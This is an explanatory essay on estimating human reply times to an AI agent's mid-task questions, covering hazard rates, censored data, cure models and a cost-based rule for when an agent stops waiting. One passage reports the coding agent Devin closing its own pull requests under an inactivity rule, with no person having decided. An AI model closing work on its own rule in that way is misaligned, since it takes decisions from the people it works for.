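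A statistical test at the 5% level rejected this model for one of 394 users, and a power law with an upper limit for 344. *On Universality in Human Correspondence Activity* (2009) applied the same kind of model to letter writers. It divided Einstein's correspondence into 54 periods, and the test rejected the model for two. A good fit shows that heavy tails alone are poor evidence for a priority queue, though it doesn't prove that priorities play no part.

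Both studies measured the gaps between the messages a person sends, which are not the same as reply times. But people can only reply when they are checking their messages, so the daily and weekly cycle should affect replies too. Kooti and colleagues did find that emails that arrived at night or at the weekend got slower replies.

Suppose someone works from nine to five on weekdays and answers waiting questions at a constant rate of one per hour during those hours. A question that arrives at nine on Tuesday has a 99.97% chance of an answer by five. One that arrives at 4:30 on Friday has only a 39% chance of an answer by five, and otherwise must wait at least until nine on Monday, 64 hours later. At the migration's holding cost, those 64 hours cost $3,200. Someone who recorded many such reply times without noting the day would see a heavy tail, even though the times are exponentially distributed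 when only working hours are counted.

This makes the calendar more useful to an agent than the details of the exponents. The agent can easily find out that it is Friday afternoon, but it can't see how the data owner ranks its question. It may also be able to see the person's other activity. *New activity pattern in human interactive dynamics* (2014) measures a reply time by how many other messages the person sends before replying, and reports that this explains the pattern of replies better than clock time does. Three hours without a reply therefore mean something different if the person has written twenty other emails in that time than if they have sent nothing.

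### Replies to AI agents

People who use coding agents also follow the working week. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a week of GitHub Copilot use in the United States in June 2026, covering 3.2 million users and 13.5 million sessions. Daytime activity reached four to five times the baseline, and activity fell substantially at night and at the weekend. Users typically sent their next message a few minutes after the agent finished its turn.

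The most detailed timings come from a much smaller group of 43 developers. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from their daily work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. According to the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, the median time before the user's next message was 1.4 minutes. One message in ten took more than 15 minutes, and one in a hundred took more than 11 hours. The average was 39.5 minutes, 28 times the median, so the times were about as skewed as those for the Yahoo email.

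However, most of these waits probably didn't end with an answer to a question. Each wait is measured from the last event in the session to the user's next message, which may be a new task, a correction or an afterthought. The figures also leave out sessions to which the user never returned, so we can't tell from them how often people never answer. The developers were often sitting in front of the agent, unlike a data owner who gets an unexpected question about someone else's migration.

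There are no good public figures for how long people take to answer a question that an agent asks mid-task. One reason may be that agents seldom ask. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who published their logs, and found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The dataset's 2 million tool calls include 8,601 uses of a tool for asking the user a question. That would be enough for a useful study of reply times, but the sample would be biased, because a session's log may never reach the dataset if the user gives up and keeps none of the agent's work.

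The evidence on permission prompts, in which an agent asks to run a command or change a file, is even weaker. SyFI TraceLab compared the total duration of Codex's tool calls with the time the tools themselves spent running. Across 338,000 calls, the difference was about 130 hours, mostly in shell commands, which often need approval. Some of that time was presumably people deciding whether to approve, but it also includes many tiny technical delays, and nobody has separated the two.

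Code review is a related kind of reply. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that the median time developers took to accept an agent's proposed changes ranged from 11 minutes to 4.3 hours, depending on the agent. These figures include only accepted changes.

A fast approval may also be weak evidence that an action is right. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. If the data owner approves the deletion after two seconds without opening the records, the agent has permission but no new evidence about whether the records are duplicates.

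## What does continued silence say about how much longer an answer will take?

After an hour without a reply, the agent in the migration example has lost $50. It also knows that its question isn't one of the 72% that get an answer within the hour, so the question is now more likely to take ten hours or never be answered. The forecast that was right when the agent sent the question is now too optimistic.

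People often expect that the longer they have waited, the sooner an answer will come, and sometimes they are right. Coull (2009), in *Neural Substrates of Mounting Temporal Expectation*, describes a caller on hold who becomes more and more convinced that "Surely it must be my turn by now." If operators take calls in order of arrival, every minute on hold brings the caller closer to the front, so the hazard rate rises. A question in someone's inbox is usually not in a queue like this.

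### Why the hazard rate falls

Suppose agents send 1,000 requests like the one in the migration. About 700 reach the owner at a desk, 250 reach the owner asleep or travelling, and 50 go to an address that nobody reads. An hour later, only about two of the 700 quick requests are still open, along with 226 of the 250 slow ones and all 50 unread ones. Nearly all the open requests are now slow or unread because the quick ones have been answered, not because any single request has become slower.

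The pool's hazard rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the open requests. The quick group gets answers at 6 per hour, the slow group at 0.1 and the hopeless group at 0. At the start the average is 0.70 · 6 + 0.25 · 0.1, or about 4.2 per hour. After an hour the quick group makes up only 0.6% of the open requests and the slow group 81%, so the average is about 0.12 per hour.

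The chance of ever getting an answer also falls. At time *t* it is (S(*t*) − 0.05)/S(*t*), because 5% of requests are never answered.

| Time since the request | Hazard rate per hour | Chance of an answer in the next hour | Chance of ever getting an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 72% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 0.72 | 18% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 0.12 | 8% | 82% |
| 2 hours | 0.08 | 8% | 80% |
| 10 hours | 0.06 | 6% | 65% |
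| 24 hours | 0.03 | 3% | 31% |

In the first hour without an answer, the hazard rate falls by a factor of about 35, but the chance of ever getting an answer falls only from 95% to 82%, so an answer is still likely but will probably be slow. Over the next 23 hours, the hazard rate falls by a factor of less than four, but the chance of ever getting an answer drops to 31%, so after a day there probably won't be one.

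*Residual Lives, Hazard Rates, and Long Tails*, a chapter of the book by Nair and colleagues, proves that the hazard of any mixture of exponential distributions, like this one, never rises. It shows that the slope of the hazard equals minus the variance of the individual rates among the requests still open. So the hazard falls quickly when those rates vary widely, and stops falling once the remaining requests all have the same rate.

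In 1963 the statistician Frank Proschan used this idea to explain why the failure rate of air-conditioning systems appeared to fall in the pooled records of a fleet of Boeing 720 airliners. The rate looked constant on each aircraft but differed between aircraft.

Requests can differ in this way even if they all go to the same person. If people do their most important tasks first, as Barabási proposed, a long silence may mean that the person considers the question less important, even if they answer others within minutes.

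The hazard can also fall because waiting itself makes a question less likely to be answered. For example, the question may slide down an inbox, since busy people seem to answer their most recent messages first. Reply times alone can't separate this effect from selection, because both produce the same falling curve. The difference doesn't matter for a forecast, but it would matter to an agent deciding whether to send a reminder. A reminder moves a buried question back to the top of the inbox, but it doesn't help if nobody reads messages sent to that address.

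### The expected remaining wait

The *expected remaining wait* is the average further wait, given silence up to time *t*. It equals the area under the survival function from *t* onwards, divided by S(*t*).

In the migration example, the average further wait is infinite from the start because one request in twenty never gets an answer. It is more useful to report the chance of ever getting an answer, which is in the table above, separately from the average further wait for requests that will get one. That wait is about 2.75 hours at the start, 8.7 hours after thirty minutes of silence and 9.9 hours after an hour. It can't go above ten hours, which is the average for the slow group.

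In other distributions the expected remaining wait grows without limit. The easiest one to work with is the *Lomax distribution*, a power law shifted so that it starts at zero:

S(t) = (1 + t/s)^(−k)

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets how quickly the tail thins out. For *k* above 1, the area under this curve from *t* onwards is

s/(k − 1) · (1 + t/s)^(1−k)

and dividing by S(t) leaves

expected remaining wait = (s + t)/(k − 1)

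If *k* is 1 or less, the area is infinite, and so is the expected remaining wait. The median is still finite, so half of the answers arrive by some definite time.

With *k* = 1.5 and *s* = 0.25 hours, the average reply time is half an hour. The table compares this distribution with an exponential that has the same average.

| Silence so far | Average further wait, Lomax | Median further wait, Lomax | Average further wait, exponential |
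|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2.5 hours | 44 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10 hours | 20.5 hours | 6 hours | 30 minutes |

Under the Lomax distribution, each hour of silence adds two hours to the expected remaining wait. Silence doesn't change the expected remaining wait under the exponential, so an agent that had waited ten hours would still expect an answer in the next half-hour or so. By then it should have noticed that its assumption was wrong, because ten hours of silence happens about once in 500 million requests under the exponential, compared with about once in 260 under this Lomax distribution.

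After ten hours without an answer, the average further wait is 20.5 hours, but half of the remaining answers arrive within six hours, as the median column shows. A few very long waits pull the average up, so an agent that told its user to expect "about twenty more hours" would usually be too pessimistic.

The Lomax distribution can come from the same selection effect as the migration's falling hazard, with a continuous range of request types in place of three. Suppose each request has its own constant answer rate λ, and the density of these rates across requests is proportional to

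λ^(k−1) · e^(−sλ)

which is a gamma distribution. A request with rate λ is still open at time *t* with probability e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives the density of rates among the requests still open:

λ^(k−1) · e^(−(s+t)λ)

This is the original density with *s* + *t* in place of *s*. The average rate among open requests is therefore *k*/(*s* + *t*), which is 6 per hour at the start, 1.2 after one hour and 0.15 after ten. So a power-law tail can appear even if each request's own rate stays constant however long it has gone unanswered.

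Dividing one by the hazard rate gives the average remaining wait only if the hazard is constant. After an hour of silence the hazard here is 1.2 per hour, so this calculation gives 50 minutes. The true average is 150 minutes, because the hazard keeps falling during the wait.

### Falling hazards without heavy tails, and the reverse

A falling hazard and a heavy tail are easy to confuse. According to Nair and colleagues, some disciplines even define a heavy tail by a remaining wait that increases with the time already waited. Their own stricter definition requires a tail heavier than that of every exponential distribution, and under it either property can occur without the other.

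The hazard can fall even when the distribution of waits has no heavy tail. If the migration example excluded the 5% of requests that never get an answer, the hazard would fall from about 4.4 per hour to 0.1, the slow group's rate, and stay there. An agent that sees the hazard drop in the first hour therefore can't yet tell from that whether the remaining wait will level off or keep growing.

The log-normal distribution has a heavy tail, but its hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero. This shape suits email, since nobody can answer a message before noticing and reading it. Nair and colleagues likewise expect the remaining wait for a reply to shrink at first, and to grow dramatically only after a few days of silence.

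How long the hazard keeps rising depends on how much reply times vary. In a log-normal distribution with a median of 47 minutes and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale, the hazard rises for about 29 minutes. The log-normal that roughly matches the Yahoo figures has the same median but a standard deviation of 2.7, and its hazard peaks after about two seconds. But the real hazard must have kept rising until about two minutes, because that was the most common reply time Kooti and colleagues found.

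The coarse records that Blenn and Van Mieghem warned about can also hide the rise completely. An agent that logs reply times to the nearest hour would conclude that the hazard falls from the start, and might treat five minutes of silence as stronger evidence of a long wait than it is.

### Nights and mornings

All of this treats every hour of silence alike, but people sleep. If an agent sends a question in the evening and has no answer by 3 am, the hazard is close to zero, but that is no reason to think the person is unreachable. The hazard rises again at 9 am.

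Records of human activity do show such rises. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) reports that the gaps between a person's phone calls have peaks at whole multiples of a day. Malmgren and colleagues found a similar excess in university email, with more gaps of 16 to 32 hours than a power law predicts. Peaks like these mean that the hazard rises. If more gaps end in one hour than in the hour before, even though fewer are still open, then the rate at which open gaps end must have increased.

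The agent can deal with this by counting only the hours in which an answer could have come. Suppose it sends a question at 4 pm on Monday. The question has a 95% chance of reaching someone who works from nine to five and answers at a rate of one per working hour, and a 5% chance of going to a dead address.

| Time | Hours of silence | Working hours of silence | Hazard rate per hour | Chance of ever getting an answer |
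|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 4 pm | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Monday, just before 5 pm | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 87% |
| Tuesday, 3 am | 11 | 1 | 0 | 87% |
| Tuesday, just after 9 am | 17 | 1 | 0.87 | 87% |
| Tuesday, noon | 20 | 4 | 0.26 | 26% |

The chance of an answer stays at 87% from 5 pm to 9 am, then falls to 26% after three more hours of silence. An agent that counted all hours alike would be far too pessimistic by 9 am. The curve in the migration example doesn't account for the time of day, so its 65% after ten hours would be too low if all ten fell at night.

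People's activity varies throughout the day and isn't confined to nine to five, so a better method gives each hour a weight. Jo, Karsai and colleagues (2011), in *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication*, did this for 322 million calls by 5.2 million customers of a European phone company. They measured how active people were at each point of the day or week and divided by the average to get an activity rate ρ that averages 1. They then replaced clock time with the running total of ρ. An hour when people are twice as active as usual counts as two hours, and an hour in the middle of the night counts as very little.

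An agent can use the same approach for replies. If *A* is the total of ρ since it sent the question, and h\* is the hazard rate measured in this adjusted time, then

hazard now = ρ(now) · h\*(A)

The selection effect is entirely in h\*, which keeps falling as the adjusted silence grows, while ρ rises and falls with the time of day. At 3 am the hazard is low because ρ is low, which is no evidence against an answer later. At 11 am on a working day ρ is high, so a low hazard must be due to a low h\*, and the agent has good reason to expect a long wait.

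If daily and weekly cycles were the whole cause of heavy tails, this adjustment would remove them, and silence measured in adjusted time would carry no information. Jo and colleagues found that heavy tails remained. They measured the unevenness of the gaps between calls with

B = (σ − m)/(σ + m)

where *m* is the average gap and σ its standard deviation. *B* is 0 for exponential gaps and close to 1 for extremely uneven ones. For one user with 200 calls in 119 days, removing the weekly pattern lowered *B* only from 0.20 to 0.17. For the most active user they examined, with 3,197 calls, it fell from 0.47 to 0.25. They concluded that the cycles make no considerable difference, which is a fair description of the first user but not of the second.

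This seems to conflict with Malmgren and colleagues' claim that cycles explain the heavy tails in email, but their model also relies on bursts of messages. Gaps between messages aren't reply times, but some people are probably slower to reply than others, and some questions probably take longer to answer, at any time of day. A long silence during working hours therefore still suggests a longer wait ahead.

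The adjustment's accuracy depends on the activity pattern it uses. Jo and colleagues warn that applying a group's average pattern to an individual can cause systematic errors, as it would for a data owner who works nights. Patterns also differ by medium. In their data, calls typically peaked in the afternoon and again in the evening, but text messages peaked at around 11 pm.

*An RNN-Survival Model to Decide Email Send Times* (2020) ranked the times to send marketing emails to each customer, and the worst were usually between midnight and 5 am. Customers opened 19.2% of the emails sent at their ten best times and 16.5% of those sent at ten random times. That gap is small compared with the difference between day and night activity, presumably because customers can still open a 3 am email in the morning.

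A pattern can also fit one person's history too closely. When Jo and colleagues treated all 119 days as a single cycle, every gap between a user's calls was the same length in adjusted time. Because such a pattern is fitted to every past silence, it is useless for judging the next one. An agent with only a few weeks of someone's messages should probably stick to a rough pattern, such as working hours and weekends.

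Weekly patterns don't account for illness or vacation. In the example above, if the person has still not answered by 5 pm on Tuesday, the calculation puts the chance of ever getting an answer at 0.2%. That is much too low, because the person may be away for a week. Their silence would look the same as that of an address nobody reads, but the hazard would rise again when they returned. An automatic out-of-office message with a return date would help the agent more than a better estimate of ρ.

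## How can reply times be estimated when some requests are still unanswered?

The forecasts so far assume that the agent already knows the survival function. A real agent has to estimate it from its own records while some of its requests are still unanswered. Suppose it has sent ten requests to the same person. Five got answers, after 2, 5, 9, 30 and 90 minutes. The other five are still pending after 20, 45, 120, 240 and 480 minutes.

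If the agent counts only the five answered requests, the median reply time is 9 minutes and the average is 27. This makes the person look fast, because slow replies aren't counted until they arrive. These figures leave out the pending requests, one of which has already waited more than five times as long as the slowest answer took.

Counting the five pending requests as refusals makes the opposite error, because the person then seems to ignore half of all requests, even though one of the five is only 20 minutes old. If these requests followed the curve in the migration example, the person would still answer about four of them.

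Each pending request is a *censored record*, meaning the agent knows only that it was unanswered when observation stopped. The true reply time must be longer than the wait so far. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) warn against using that wait as the reply time and against dropping censored records. They simulated 1,000 durations with a true median of 25, about 31% of them censored. Dropping the censored durations gave a median of 22.06. The standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, gave 25.09.

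### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates S(*t*), the probability that a request stays open past time *t*. It counts a pending request as open for as long as the agent has watched it, then drops it from the calculation. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) explains the estimate as a product of conditional probabilities. If *n* requests are open and under observation just before a reply time, and *d* of them are answered at that time, the share that stays open is (*n* − *d*)/*n*. S(*t*) is the product of these shares for all reply times up to *t*.

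| Reply time | Open and under observation | Share that stays open | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 5 minutes | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 9 minutes | 8 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
| 90 minutes | 4 | 3/4 | 0.44 |

Seven requests are open after the reply at 9 minutes, but only six count at 30 minutes, because one of the seven is only 20 minutes old and the agent doesn't know how much longer it will go unanswered. The last row leaves out the 45-minute-old request for the same reason. The estimate first falls below one half at 90 minutes, so the estimated median reply time is 90 minutes, ten times the median among the answered requests.

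An estimate from only ten requests is still very uncertain. By Greenwood's formula, which D'Arrigo and colleagues give for the variance, the last figure has a standard error of 0.17. A rough 95% interval for the share still unanswered after 90 minutes is therefore 10% to 78%.

The method also assumes that censored requests are as likely to be answered later as those still under observation. That is reasonable if the agent checks its records at an arbitrary moment. The assumption fails if the agent stops watching questions it suspects nobody will answer, because the remaining ones are then unusually likely to get a reply. Old records can also mislead if the person has since become busier or changed jobs.

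An event that rules out an answer is not censoring. Suppose an agent sends 100 requests, 20 bounce immediately because the address no longer exists, and the other 80 get answers within the hour. If the agent treats the bounced requests as censored, its estimate of S(*t*) falls to zero, although a fifth of the requests will never get an answer. Alligon and colleagues describe the same mistake in research on stem cell transplants. Treating patients who died as censored gave a 51.5% chance of relapse within five years, compared with 31.6% when the analysis accounted for the fact that dead patients can't relapse.

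### Never answered, or just very slow?

In the example of ten requests, the Kaplan-Meier curve stays at 0.44 from 90 minutes until the data end at 480. It is tempting to conclude that this person never answers 44% of requests. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who seem to be cured but may yet relapse, and they use *cure models* for it. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, give the standard form, which dates from 1949 and 1952:

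S(t) = p + (1 − p) · S₀(t)

Here *p* is the share of requests that are never answered, and S₀(*t*) is the survival function of the requests that will eventually be answered. In the migration example, *p* is 0.05.

Reply times are hard to estimate because a request that will never be answered looks exactly like one that will be answered very late, until the answer comes. The table shows the migration curve between two alternatives. In all three, 70% of requests get a quick reply, after 10 minutes on average, and only the other 30% differ.

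| Time since the request | None never answered, slow mean 12 hours | 5% never answered, slow mean 10 hours | 15% never answered, slow mean 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 27.8% | 27.8% | 27.9% |
| 2 hours | 25.4% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| 10 hours | 13.0% | 14.2% | 17.8% |
| 24 hours | 4.1% | 7.3% | 15.3% |
| 48 hours | 0.5% | 5.2% | 15.0% |

After two hours, the outer columns differ by about a third of a percentage point, which is less than the random error in the share still open, even with 10,000 requests. After two days, 50 requests would usually be enough to tell them apart, since seven or eight would still be open under one column and probably none under the other.

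Silva-Resende and colleagues warn that stopping too early often overestimates *p*, because slow cases get counted as permanent ones. A long flat stretch in the curve also doesn't prove that some requests will never be answered. According to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024), researchers take a long plateau with many censored records as a sign that they have watched long enough, but judging this by eye is often ambiguous. In the ten-request example, the plateau rests on three pending requests, only one of which the agent has watched for more than four hours.

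Strictly, the agent would have to watch for at least as long as the slowest possible reply could take, which is forever if reply times are exponential or heavy-tailed. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) uses a looser standard: observation is "practically" sufficient if the chance of an event after it ends is very small. In the migration example, only 1% of the requests that will get an answer are still open after about 33 hours. Under the square-root law that fitted Darwin's and Einstein's letters, if 10% are still open after a day, that share falls to 1% only after 100 days.

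Silva-Resende and colleagues also describe a standard based on when a patient who is still alive has a 95% chance of being cured. Equivalently, an open request in the migration has a 95% chance of never being answered after about 45 hours of silence. All such calculations rely on the fitted curve beyond the end of the data. An agent that had watched for only two hours could fit any column of the table and be confident in a very different answer.

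### Estimates from a few requests

The raw never-answer share is unreliable when an agent has sent a person only a few questions. With three questions, the share is 67% if the person ignored two and zero if the person answered all three.

The agent can do better by starting from a *prior*, an estimate based on what it knows about other people. Suppose 5% of requests across the company never get an answer, and the agent gives this experience the weight of 20 requests, one of them ignored. Its estimate for an individual is then

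(1 + requests ignored)/(20 + requests sent)

This gives 13% for the person who ignored two of three requests and 4% for the person who answered all three. If someone ignores 40 of 60, the estimate rises to 51%, because the person's own record now outweighs the prior. The prior's weight should depend on how much people differ. It should count for hundreds of requests if everyone in the company behaves alike, but for only a few if some people answer everything and others nothing.

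The formula requires requests with known outcomes, but a pending request can count as a fraction of an ignored one. After an hour without a reply, for example, the migration curve gives an 18% chance that no answer will ever come, so the request adds about 0.18 to the count of ignored requests.

A prior can't make up for watching requests too briefly. If the agent never watches a request for more than two hours, its data fit every column of the table above about equally well, so its estimate of the share of requests that are never answered will stay close to the prior even after thousands of requests.

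### How a timeout spoils the agent's own records

Suppose the migration agent has a timeout of one hour, after which it falls back and closes the request. Of every 100 requests, 72 get an answer within the hour. Of the 28 still open, 23 would have received an answer later, but the agent never sees those answers. The average reply time in its records is 10.5 minutes, while the true average for requests that eventually get an answer is 2.75 hours. If it also counts the 28 as refusals, it puts the never-answered share at 28% when it is 5%.

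The error can compound. Suppose the agent regularly resets its timeout to the time by which 95% of its recorded replies had arrived. Each timeout cuts off the replies that would have justified a longer one. A timeout that starts at 60 minutes drops to 32, then 25, then 21, even though the person's behaviour hasn't changed.

Recording the 28 requests as censored at one hour makes the Kaplan-Meier curve accurate up to one hour. The curve gives no estimate after that, so the agent still can't tell whether waiting longer would have been worthwhile.

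Advertisers have a similar problem, because someone may click on an advertisement today and buy the product weeks later. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) models this delay to help decide whether a user who hasn't bought anything counts as a "no" or it is too early to tell. In *TWICE*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) write the share of clicks that lead to a purchase within a short window as the share that eventually will, multiplied by the fraction of those purchases that arrive in time. Data from the short window give only the result of this multiplication, not the two factors. In the migration, if 72% of requests are answered within an hour, it could be that 95% will eventually be answered, 76% of those within the hour, or that only 72% will ever be answered, all within the hour.

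Li and colleagues solve this by continuing to record purchases after the short window has closed and using them to learn the delays. In a live test on the advertising system of the video app Kwai, their method increased purchases and other conversions by about 2%. An agent can also keep recording late answers with almost no loss, because an open question doesn't delay the task once work has resumed. It can fall back after an hour, leave the question open, and record any answer that comes on Thursday. If it tells the person that it no longer needs an answer, it should record the request as censored at that moment.

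The agent also needs to log each request when it sends it. If its only record is a folder of replies, pending requests don't appear in the data, not even as censored records. Epidemiologists call this *right truncation*. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from early 2020, when estimates of the average time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms were 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. The correction raised the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14.

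The bias gets worse when the number of requests is growing. Suppose half of all requests are answered the same day and half exactly a week later. A company's agents sent 10 requests a day last week and now send 40. Today they receive 20 replies to today's requests and 5 to requests from a week ago, so 80% of today's replies are same-day, even though only half of all requests are answered that quickly. Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by when the delay began, here the day the agent sent the request, and allowing for delays that haven't ended.

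### Replies that no person gave

A request can be closed without anyone answering it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents proposed changes to make software run faster. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project can merge or reject. The median time was 1.2 hours for merged requests and 24.3 hours for rejected ones, but these figures may not show how long people take to accept or reject a change.

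But in 37 of the 480 rejections, the coding agent Devin closed its own pull request under an inactivity rule, after a median of 209.8 hours. In one case, it closed the request a second after posting "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days". Nobody had commented on that request, and 26 of the 37 contained no text from a person. Qi and colleagues point out that these times reflect Devin's rule and not a human decision. In an estimate of how long people take to decide, they are censored records, because no person had decided by the time Devin closed the request.

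People who use Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually open the pull request under their own account and merge it themselves. Such self-merges account for 209 of the merges that came within an hour, or about two thirds. They measure how quickly people accept work from an agent they are already using, which is a poor guide to how quickly a stranger would answer the agent's question.

The 57% acceptance rate excludes another 157 pull requests that were still open when the data ended. The rate would be 50% if all of them were rejected and 62% if all were merged. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026), a study of the research software platform Galaxy, instead keeps open pull requests as censored records in a Kaplan-Meier analysis.

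The same study also covers 6,235 discussions on Galaxy's help forum. Of these, 53% had an accepted answer, which came after a median of 1.13 days and an average of 65 days. So only about 26% of all the discussions had an accepted answer within 1.13 days. Some of the 47% without an accepted answer may have received a good one that nobody marked as accepted.

### Predicting when someone will be available

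The estimates above treat all requests to a person alike, but an agent often knows more, such as the hour or what is on the person's calendar. *Coordinate* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2002; online copy 2013) describes a Microsoft Research system that used such information to forecast when someone would return to their desk. It grew out of Priorities, a program that forwarded urgent emails to a user's phone. Early versions of Priorities waited until the user had been away from the computer for a fixed period before forwarding a message. A later version used its log of similar absences to forecast how much longer the user would be away, given the time away so far, the time of day, the weekday and the calendar. If the absence was likely to be long, the program could forward the message at once instead of waiting, say, 30 minutes.

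This is the same calculation as the expected remaining wait, applied to absences instead of replies. A few weeks of monitoring gave enough data for useful forecasts. When there were too few similar cases, the program broadened its search, for example by matching less strictly on time of day, weekday or meetings. Like a prior, this trades some relevance for a larger sample.

Coordinate added data from several devices and learned to predict which calendar appointments the user would attend. The researchers trained the model on the first 559 of one user's 659 appointments and tested it on the last 100. It correctly predicted attendance for 92% of those. The user attended 64% of all the appointments, so always guessing "attended" would have been right about that often. The model was 81% accurate at predicting whether the user considered a meeting a bad, acceptable or good time for an interruption.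 The results are impressive for such simple data, but they come from a single calendar, and only the research team had used the system.

A person may also be at their desk and not answer a question. Kooti and colleagues trained a model on the first 75% of each pair's email replies and tested it on the rest. It distinguished the fastest third of replies from the slowest third with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for guessing. When the middle third was included, assuming that the next reply would be as fast as the last one was right about half the time. The model did about as well with seven measures of past reply times as with all 83 inputs, which also included the hour, the weekday and both people's workload. An agent with a decent history of someone's replies may therefore gain little from a more elaborate model.

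Replies sent from phones took a median of 28 minutes, compared with 62 minutes from desktop computers. However, the agent doesn't know which device someone will reply from, and people may choose the phone for questions that need only a short answer.

Khatoonabadi, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests*, made similar predictions for 20 large open-source projects, excluding responses from bots. Pull requests tended to get a first response sooner if they arrived early in the week and had a short description. Models trained on other projects also beat a simple baseline, which is useful for a project with little history.

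One of their inputs was the maintainers' median response time over the previous three months, calculated only from pull requests the maintainers had responded to. Maintainers who answer half their requests within minutes and ignore the rest would look extremely responsive by this measure. Kooti and colleagues' accuracy figures likewise cover only emails that got a reply. An agent that uses predictions like these to decide how long to wait has to multiply them by the chance that an answer will come at all.

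## When should the agent stop waiting?

An agent that holds for one more minute pays for that minute and gets a small chance that the answer arrives during it. In the migration example, a minute costs 83 cents and an answer saves the $600 cost of falling back. Holding is worth it as long as the chance of an answer in the next minute is above 0.14%, which is 83 cents divided by $600. Per hour, the break-even hazard rate is 50/600, or 0.083. (This leaves out proceeding, which is cheaper on average but risks a loss that nobody can undo.)

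### Deriving the rule

Let *c* be the loss per hour of waiting and *F* the loss from the best action that doesn't need an answer. The agent plans to wait until time *T*, then take that action if it still has no reply.

It pays *c* for every hour that the request stays open, up to *T*. The expected number of hours of holding is the area under S from 0 to *T*. The agent pays *F* only if the request is still open at *T*, which has probability S(*T*). The expected cost is therefore

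C(T) = c · ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt + F · S(T)

To see how this changes with *T*, take the derivative. The first term grows at the rate *c* · S(*T*). The second changes at the rate *F* · S′(*T*), and S′(*T*) = −h(*T*) · S(*T*) by the definition of the hazard rate. Together,

C′(T) = S(T) · (c − F · h(T))

S(*T*) can't be negative, so the sign of the expression depends only on the bracket. Holding a little longer lowers the expected cost while h(*T*) is above *c*/*F* and raises it while h(*T*) is below. The holding cost already incurred doesn't affect the choice.

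### Falling, constant and rising hazards

If the hazard keeps falling, stopping later lowers the expected loss until the hazard reaches *c*/*F* and raises it afterwards, so that is the one best time to stop. If the hazard starts below *c*/*F*, the agent should act at once. If it never gets that low, the agent should wait for an answer.

With a constant hazard λ, the bracket never changes sign. The expected cost is

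C(T) = (c/λ) · (1 − e^(−λT)) + F · e^(−λT)

This is a weighted average of *c*/λ, the expected cost of holding until a reply comes, and *F*, the cost of acting now. An average can't be lower than the smaller of the two, so no stopping time in between has a lower expected cost than the better of these options. The agent only has to compare the average reply time with *F*/*c*, which is twelve hours in the migration. If replies took ten hours on average, the agent should hold until the answer came, at an expected cost of $500. If they took fifteen hours, holding would cost an expected $750, so the agent should fall back immediately.

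When the hazard rises, the best choice is also either to fall back at once or to wait until the answer comes, and the worst time to stop is when h(*T*) equals *c*/*F*. Suppose someone is certain to answer within 20 hours and is equally likely to do so at any moment in that period. The hazard is 1/(20 − *t*), which starts at 0.05 and reaches *c*/*F*, or 0.083, after eight hours. Falling back at once costs $600, and waiting for the answer costs $500 on average. Stopping after eight hours costs $680 on average, because the agent pays for the hours when an answer is less likely and then stops just as an answer becomes likely enough to justify waiting.

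In practice, the hazard can fall and then rise again, for example overnight. Suppose the earlier question is sent at 4 pm on Monday to someone who answers at a rate of one per working hour, with a 5% chance that the address is dead. At 5 pm the hazard drops to zero. Holding the migration until 9 am would cost $800, more than the $600 fallback, so the agent should fall back at 5 pm. If another task had the same fallback cost but cost only $10 an hour to hold, the night would cost $160, and the chance of eventually getting an answer would still be 87%. Holding that task overnight and then until about 3 pm on Tuesday would have an expected further cost of about $250, far less than the $600 cost of falling back on Monday evening.

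So a hazard below *c*/*F* is a reason to stop only if no later period makes up for it. At time *t*, the agent should keep holding if there is any later time *T* for which

F · (S(t) − S(T)) > c · ∫ₜᵀ S(u) du

If we divide both sides by S(*t*), the left side becomes the expected saving from an answer that arrives between *t* and *T*, and the right side becomes the expected loss from waiting for it.

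### The best stopping time for the migration

The migration's hazard starts at 4.2 per hour and falls to 0.083 per hour after about 1.5 hours, so the agent should wait that long and then restore the old database.

| Stop after | Chance of no answer by then | Total cost if there is none | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $600 | $600 |
| 10 minutes | 55% | $608 | $338 |
| 30 minutes | 32% | $625 | $206 |
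| 1.5 hours | 27% | $675 | $186 |
| 10 hours | 14% | $1,100 | $195 |
| 24 hours | 7% | $1,800 | $223 |
| 1 week | 5% | $9,000 | $581 |

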